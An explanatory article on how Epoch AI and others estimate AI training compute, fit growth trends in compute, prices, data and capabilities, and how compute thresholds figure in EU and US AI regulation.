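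An estimate can also start from a company's total supply of chips. A calculation on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI* does this for Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026. It assumes that 300 megawatts of power went to the training run, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, these chips could perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so three months at 40 percent utilization would give about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, also guessed about 10^27 FLOP from Anthropic's overall compute.

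The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how many chips Anthropic used and for how long, and outsiders don't know either. A company's total supply of chips sets only an upper limit on one training run, because the company also uses them to serve customers and run experiments.

A company's total compute spending is also a poor guide to the size of any one training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute bill for July through September 2026 at almost $10 billion. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending.

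### Sparse models, reinforcement learning and data from other models

Several developments since GPT-3 make the basic formula harder to apply. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many smaller networks, called experts. When Epoch AI estimates compute, it therefore counts only the parameters that are active for each token. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate eight times too high. When a developer publishes only the total, the estimate can be far off.

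The computation used for reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), is harder to estimate because developers disclose little about it. When the model attempts a problem, generating each token of its answer takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on that token takes about six more. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them the developer used for training.

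Epoch AI defines a model's training compute to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, the additional training that follows. Its database has a separate field for fine-tuning compute, but only 260 models have a figure in it. For a recent model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, even a careful count of the pretraining operations could miss a substantial part of the total.

Training done after pretraining also weakens the connection between compute and test scores. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up this later training. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

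Developers also train models on text written by other models, called synthetic data. In distillation, they train a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Training the stronger model and generating its outputs both take compute. Epoch AI's estimation guide has no rule for synthetic data or distillation, though it does count the compute used to train a pretrained model that a developer builds on directly. The total for a fine-tuned large model therefore includes the large model's original training, while the total for a small model distilled from the same large model may not. The smaller total would accurately count the operations in that training run but understate the resources needed to start from nothing.

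### Anthropic's disclosure as a test

In a rare disclosure, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same on social media and added that many of the models had taken considerably fewer than 10^26.

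These were still very large training runs, since 10^26 FLOP is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The low number therefore isn't just the result of leaving out those later stages.

Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. As the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

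Anthropic's data also show how estimates based on test scores can go wrong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An outsider who saw only the scores might have concluded that each model came from a larger pretraining run than the last.

The disclosure most clearly challenges an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov reasoned that some of the Opus models were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and lowered the guess to about a quarter of the original.

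The counting formula shows how modest changes in the inputs could produce such a large revision. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The new assumptions are 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The parameter count appears twice because developers are assumed to use more data for larger models. Overestimating it by a factor of 1.4 therefore roughly doubles the compute estimate, and the error in the data doubles it again.

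The larger guesses for Mythos may still be right, because Anthropic's statement was only about "most" models. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, its generally available counterpart, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The disclosure is a less direct test of Epoch AI's estimates. Press reports don't name any estimator whose figures were too high, and a ceiling for "most" models doesn't establish the figure for any one of them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a database update on November 24, ten days before Kaplan's article, so the estimates in that version couldn't have reflected it.

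The disclosure could also be consistent with an Epoch AI entry that was well off. A "Speculative" estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP has a range from about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27, so if the true figure were 8 × 10^25, the estimate would be almost four times too high but still within its stated error. The label also doesn't account for the possibility that most of the errors go in the same direction. Random errors tend to cancel out when someone averages over many models or fits a trend to them, but a shared mistake about efficiency does not.

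Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, says that McCandlish used them to argue that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs. Outsiders can't verify the claim. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and Anthropic was also proposing a lower legal threshold that it expected to affect its own models more than most other companies'. It is hard to see what the company would gain by understating its compute, so the claim is probably true.

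Estimates for OpenAI, Google and other secretive developers may also be too high, because they depend on similar evidence and analysts may have made the same assumptions that led them to overestimate Anthropic's models. Nesov has already corrected for the overestimate by lowering the expected compute for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27. However, Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, the error for the others should be smaller, and dividing every undisclosed estimate by four would be a mistake. For now, it makes sense to treat a point estimate for a 2026 model whose training compute is undisclosed as more likely too high than too low, especially if the estimate came from test scores or the developer's total supply of chips.

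## Turning estimates into trends

An estimate of a model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of three and still help to measure growth. If every estimate in a series is double the true value, the growth rate is still correct, because the first and last estimates are off by the same factor. The rate is wrong when the errors change over time, or when the kind of model in the sample changes.

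### Fitting the line

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Epoch AI plots its estimates on this scale against release dates, fits a straight line to them, and converts the slope into a yearly growth factor. A slope of 0.7 steps a year means growth of 10^0.7, or about 5 times a year.

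Before fitting a trend line, the researchers have to choose which models to include and a start date. A sample of all notable models shows how compute grew across the field, while a sample of only the largest models at each date shows how the biggest training runs grew. The researchers then report an interval around the growth rate, often by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the slope varies. The interval reflects the scatter of the points, but it doesn't account for a poor choice of sample or a mistake common to all the recent estimates.

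People often quote the slope as a doubling time instead. For growth of 2.5 times a year, it is

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 9.1 months.

### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the group's 2022 paper, fitted lines like these to its 123 milestone systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, a rule of thumb for how fast chips improve. It then doubled about every six months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, some companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. The paper fitted a separate line to these large systems, with a doubling time of about ten months.

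Those results are now out of date. The last row of the table below shows the current figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, whose sample consists of language models that were among the five largest when released.

| Sample | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone systems | 1952 to 2010 | 20 months | 1.5 times |
| Milestone systems of ordinary size | 2010 to 2022 | 6 months | 4 times |
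| Unusually large systems | late 2015 to 2022 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

Training compute grew more slowly for the unusually large systems than for the ordinary ones, probably because the group began with some enormous training runs, such as those for DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which flattened the trend line. The choice of trend matters a lot for forecasts. Over five years, growth of 2.3 times a year multiplies compute by 64, while growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by more than 3,000. OpenAI's earlier post "AI and compute" had put growth too high. It looked only at the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year, which did not last.

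Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for its current figure. It names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. A line drawn from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025 would show growth of only 4.2 times a year. GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time, so starting from it makes later growth look slower. Fitting a line to many models reduces the influence of any one of them.

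### New computing capacity

Epoch AI tracks the growth of the industry's hardware by estimating how many AI chips companies sell each quarter and how much computing each chip can do. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that the estimates draw on financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip companies often don't publish exact sales.

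Epoch AI has lowered its headline growth figure for this series. Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (interval 2.7 to 4.1). By November 2026 the figure was 2.5 times a year since 2024, below the earlier interval, with a doubling time of 9 months. Most of the change comes from the later start date, which excludes 2023, when capacity additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT.

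The newer figure describes additions to capacity. Total capacity grows at the same rate only if sales have been growing steadily for a long time. After a surge like the one in 2023, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, since the chips already installed are few compared with the new ones. Growth may also have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the latest quarter covered.

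Counting operations per second leaves out memory and communication between chips, which also affect how useful new hardware is. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which takes these factors into account, grew 4.6 times. A quoted growth rate could refer to either kind of capacity, so readers need to check which one it means.

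### The price of a fixed level of performance

Measuring a price trend requires a product that stays the same, but companies keep replacing their AI models. Epoch AI therefore fixes a benchmark score and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) used six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27 times a year. Epoch AI reported 40 times a year, based on the line through all six price records.

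The evidence for the 900-fold figure is much weaker. The figure matches the price data for reaching GPT-4o's score on the same test, which come from four models released within seven months. The price fell by a factor of about 60 over that period, and the yearly rate comes from extending the fitted line for another five months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines might not persist.

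Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a single average for the fall in AI prices, 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, prices fall about 13-fold in a year, to 0.53^4, or about 0.08, of their starting level. The underlying study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It measures the cost per question, which accounts for the number of tokens a model needs to answer. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics but only 7 to 10 for games.

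The fall also slows as a performance level ages, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. A sample with many new levels will therefore give a faster average than one with old levels. This helps explain the article's most striking example, a 725-fold drop in under 18 months for a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. At the average rate, the drop would have been about 47-fold.

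Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Unadjusted prices fell by about 10 percent. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used more tokens.

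The two estimates, a halving and a 13-fold fall, most likely differ because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the market's prices more broadly. A customer who switches models at every opportunity could save nearly as much as Epoch AI's figure suggests, but most customers won't. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may come from investors' subsidies rather than cheaper technology.

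### The stock of human-written text

Training datasets have also grown quickly, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the growth of datasets with the available supply and predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text, probably before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and predicted that datasets would match it between 2026 and 2032.

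The revision followed new evidence that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles, and that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss. Both findings raised the estimate of the effective stock of text.

A rough calculation shows why the date is less uncertain than the stock. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets grow 2.5 times a year from there, they reach 300 trillion tokens after

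ln(300 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 3.3 years,

or in the second half of 2027. A stock of 100 trillion would bring the date forward to 2026, and a stock of 1,000 trillion would delay it only until late 2028. The calculation depends more on whether dataset growth continues, which is hard to check now that the leading companies rarely disclose the size of their datasets. They can also use synthetic data, so reaching the limit of human-written text wouldn't necessarily stop models from improving.

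### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. Researchers then move to harder ones, but often nobody tests the old models on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects the old benchmarks to the new ones, using a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study that Google DeepMind commissioned. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

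The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula that Epoch AI publishes for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score rises as models get better. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. The same model should get 59 percent on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

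Only the scores are known at the start, so the computer has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. It can do this because some models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | no score |
| Middle model | 73% | 27% |
| New model | no score | 50% |

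If the old model has a capability of 130, benchmark A must have a difficulty of 130. The middle model scored 73 percent on A, which puts its capability 10 points higher, at 140, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × 10)) = 0.73. It scored 27 percent on B, so B's difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability, at 150. The new model's capability is also 150, which is 20 points above the old model's, although the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 88 percent on A.

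The real index does this for all models and 41 benchmarks at once. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a model doesn't score higher just for being newer or larger.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian method. The computer now works out how probable different values are, given the scores, instead of looking for a single best set of values. A model's ECI is the average of its probable values, and Epoch AI reports a range that contains the true value with 90 percent probability if the method's assumptions are right. The method allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others and for scores varying less near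 0 and 100 percent. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent, they vary by 6 points around an expected score of 90 percent.

The change hardly affected the ranking. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The main benefit is that Epoch AI can now compare two models directly. For example, it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, whereas a ranking would show only which model scored higher.

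Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, passing the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The effect of a five-point lead on scores depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 174, Fable should score 50 percent. Astra should score 40 percent if the benchmark's slope is 0.08 and 26 percent if it is 0.21.

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

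Epoch AI says an ECI value means nothing by itself. A model that scores 174 isn't 16 percent better than one that scores 150. Equal steps on the scale are equal only under the formula, and a ten-point rise doesn't necessarily bring the same increase in economic value each time.

A single number also can't describe a model with uneven skills, so a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. Comparing models with people is even harder, since most people find ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. The index doesn't measure how well a model does a job, either. The two models with the highest scores were among the six that fell short on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

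### Algorithmic progress and OpenAI's loss curve

With a capability score for each model and an estimate of its training compute, researchers can estimate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues found that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. Earlier research based on how well models predict text had found a halving time of around eight months, with an interval from 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to yearly reductions of 1.5 to 64 times, so the two results agree, but mainly because the earlier one was so uncertain.

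Multiplying the sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms by the fivefold growth in training compute gives a 30-fold yearly increase in effective compute, the compute developers would need without better algorithms. On these figures, algorithms and compute contribute about equally, but Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. If estimates of recent models' compute are too high, Epoch AI's figures should be closer to his view, because the same gain in capability would have needed less compute. For example, if two models were released two years apart and the later one's compute was overestimated fourfold, a calculated rate of algorithmic progress of 6 times a year would mean a true rate of 12 times a year.

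In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text after pretraining. The measure was log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two connected lines to the data. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026, so the analysis is not entirely independent of Epoch AI.

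The steeper line doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because loss also depends on compute and data. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so training on more code could also lower the loss. If loss fell by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 30-fold a year before the break, the new slope would require about ten tenfold increases a year, which is hard to believe.

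A more ordinary explanation is that the old slope was unusually shallow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw thinks this should be the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. The explanation fits the arithmetic better than a sudden sevenfold speedup does. It also implies that the steep decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, which new data could test.

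The ECI didn't show a matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on problems that require long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note received less review than its usual reports. Until someone tests the hypothesis, neither the loss curve nor the ECI can settle how fast algorithms are improving.

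### How a trend can mislead

A trend line through the best models' scores can bend because a different company has taken the lead. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the ECI data by company and found that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, though the highest scores alone could make it look as if the whole industry sped up twice. The data for each company are sparse, so the exact timing is uncertain, but plotting companies separately is an easy way to check any trend among the best models.

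Missing disclosures do the most damage at the right-hand end of a graph, where the points for the newest models are fewer and have wider error bars. If estimates at the end of a five-year series are four times too high and those at the beginning are correct, measured growth of 5 times a year is really 3.8 times. Plots of capability against compute are also skewed because the models with known compute aren't typical. Such data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply to Epoch AI's launch post for the ECI. A line fitted to the remaining points therefore reflects open models more than the leading commercial ones.

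Saturated benchmarks make very different models look alike. By the ECI formula, Astra should score 99.3 percent on ARC-AGI and Fable 99.7 percent, a difference that a couple of badly written questions could erase. Scores flatten out just below 100 percent even though the models are still improving. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability if its developers tune it to the benchmark or train it on the questions. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do more of this tuning. If so, the index understates how far these models trail closed ones.

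Such contamination can distort a trend without changing the ranking. When Zhu removed the suspect benchmarks from the price study, the models' estimated capabilities stayed in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.998, but the gaps between them changed and the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points. Zhu didn't test the ECI, but it relies on the same kind of statistical model, so its ranking is probably more reliable than its figure of 14 points a year. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has started reviewing benchmarks for flaws, which should help if it removes or corrects the bad ones.

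Extrapolation fails when the growth rate changes. Someone who assumed at the end of 2023 that quarterly capacity additions would keep growing sixfold a year would have expected a 216-fold increase in three years, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year gives about a 16-fold increase. On the graph, new points then fall on the same side of the trend line, but it takes several to distinguish a change in the growth rate from ordinary scatter.

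For this reason, Epoch AI has changed its account of when AI capabilities accelerated. It first fitted one line with a single break and reported that growth in the highest ECI had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It later tried several kinds of curve and compared how well each predicted data withheld from the fitting, which is a better test than judging the fit by eye. For three of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. The three measures could still share a bias, because developers have concentrated on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain.

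Fable 5.2 scored above the trend line for reasoning models. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the highest score rose by 24 points, or 19 points a year, compared with the trend of 14 points a year. This could be the start of another acceleration, but the comparison uses only two models, and Epoch AI cautions that Fable's score is a single data point.

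## Using Epoch AI's figures in law and in forecasts

Many people who see Epoch AI's trend lines will never check how it fitted them. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, including mentions in a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI. But a citation doesn't show that a figure mattered, because an author may mention it in passing, and a government may pay for advice and then not follow it.

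### Citations, advice and influence

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers about the EU's AI law, cites Epoch AI only to say that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. ICFG's *Advanced AI*, a think tank's brief on EU policy, relies on Epoch AI much more. It names the institute's work on compute trends as one of its two most valuable sources and thanks Sevilla and Heim for comments. Stanford's AI Index commissioned a joint report with Epoch AI on the cost of developing AI, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote in Epoch AI's 2025 survey that colleagues at the Index use Epoch AI's material extensively.

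Some governments also get advice directly. An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave "support and input" throughout a 2025 project in which Epoch AI forecast how many models would cross various compute thresholds. In the EU, Sevilla and Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study recommended raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

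The Commission doesn't seem to have taken that advice. The Joint Research Centre's outside experts finished their work in June 2025 and also contributed to the Commission's guidelines for developers, but the Commission's explanation of those guidelines still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission can change the number later, so this isn't a rejection, but the study isn't an example of Epoch AI's people changing a legal threshold.

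The evidence of influence on companies and forecasters is better, because some of them have described how they use the figures. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses the "Rosetta Stone" method to understand its internal models, and that this supports a wide variety of decisions. Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in its report on its Claude Mythos model, as Zvi noted in *Claude Mythos #3*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the index to estimate the recent rate of software progress and put the result into a model of when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI solicited the statements from Shah and Lifland for its impact report, but both are specific enough to be useful evidence.

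### Who chose 10^25 and 10^26

People sometimes credit Epoch AI's data with setting the compute thresholds in AI law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

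The European threshold was in a compromise text by early December 2023, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the wider agreement on foundation models to the European Commission and to proposals from Spain, then holding the EU Council presidency. Neither account credits Epoch AI with the threshold. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, thought it was too high. He knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it, and relied on a study by The Future Society, a different nonprofit.

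Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla, wrote that lawmakers "likely" chose 10^25 to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. If the negotiators had taken the number from Sevilla's institute, he would probably have known, and the group would have had no reason to guess.

The evidence suggests that the American number came from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz alleged that RAND had an outsized role in drafting the order, particularly the section with the reporting rules. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had shaped it, but RAND's chief executive had acknowledged helping the White House. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. It is still unclear who proposed 10^26.

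Epoch AI's estimates may have reached the drafters indirectly, since few other public sources existed. But it is unproven that the estimates determined either threshold. The Commission cited Epoch AI on the cost of reaching 10^25, but only after the negotiators had agreed on that number.

The two thresholds had different effects. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order. So the order never applied to a released model that Epoch AI places above its threshold. The EU threshold soon covered many more models than the handful Hacker knew of. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted this in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), reasoning that many companies, including Europe's Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, while very few had spent $100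 million.

### Counting the models above a threshold

A regulator with a compute threshold needs to know how many models the threshold covers. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP by checking the releases of companies with enough chips, the top scores on benchmarks and the most-downloaded large models. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models. Another 22 were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule them out.

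The count of 33 models is uncertain, partly because eight of them have no compute estimate. Epoch AI included those eight because of their performance and their developers' resources. One of them is OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI says it doesn't count releases built on the same base model separately, but it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. If the base model was GPT-4o itself, Epoch AI counted one training run twice.

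Other entries lie almost exactly on the threshold. Inflection AI said it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that gives

0.40 × 2.1 × 10^25 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the line. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it performed better than Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25. That's a reasonable judgment, but a company facing legal duties could dispute it.

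Estimates from benchmark scores can also put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the threshold. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list with benchmark-based estimates of 1.6 × 10^25. If those estimates are too high by the average factor, neither model belongs on the list.

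For future years, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from three inputs: the money spent on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then uses the pattern since 2010 to estimate how many notable models will come out and how their compute will compare with the largest run. Finally, it draws models at random from the resulting distribution and counts those above a given compute threshold.

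The count accelerates because a fixed threshold becomes a smaller fraction of the largest run. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so in February 2025 a model needed about 22 percent of the leader's compute to cross 10^26. If the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, it reaches

4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6^2 ≈ 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP

two years later. A developer with about one percent of the leader's compute would then cross the line.

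| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI tested the method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many models would exceed four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 with data up to 2019. An error of five matters a lot if the expected count is ten, but hardly at all if it is in the hundreds. Because the test only extended the trend in training compute, it provides little evidence about whether the spending scenarios are realistic.

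The forecast covers only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. By May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. A regulator may also count models differently from Epoch AI. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. But EU guidelines count a modified model as new if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

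An earlier projection by Erben and colleagues, also based on Epoch AI's database, had much wider error bars. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, it put the cumulative number of models above 10^25 anywhere from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide for a regulator to use in hiring staff. Both projections indicate that a fixed threshold will cover many more models within a few years, even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

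### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

A compute threshold is a substitute for measuring what a model can do. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the compute before training begins, when no model exists to test. But as algorithms improve, a model trained with less compute than the threshold can have capabilities that once required more.

Epoch AI's threshold report gives a range of estimates for this progress, from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 was just capable enough to worry a regulator. Three years later, an equally capable model would need between

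10^25 ÷ 1.8^3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and 10^25 ÷ 5.3^3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

To keep covering the same capability at the lower figure, a regulator would have to include the hundreds of models above 10^23, most of them of no concern. If the threshold stays the same, it covers more and more ordinary models as budgets grow, while some capable ones stay below it.

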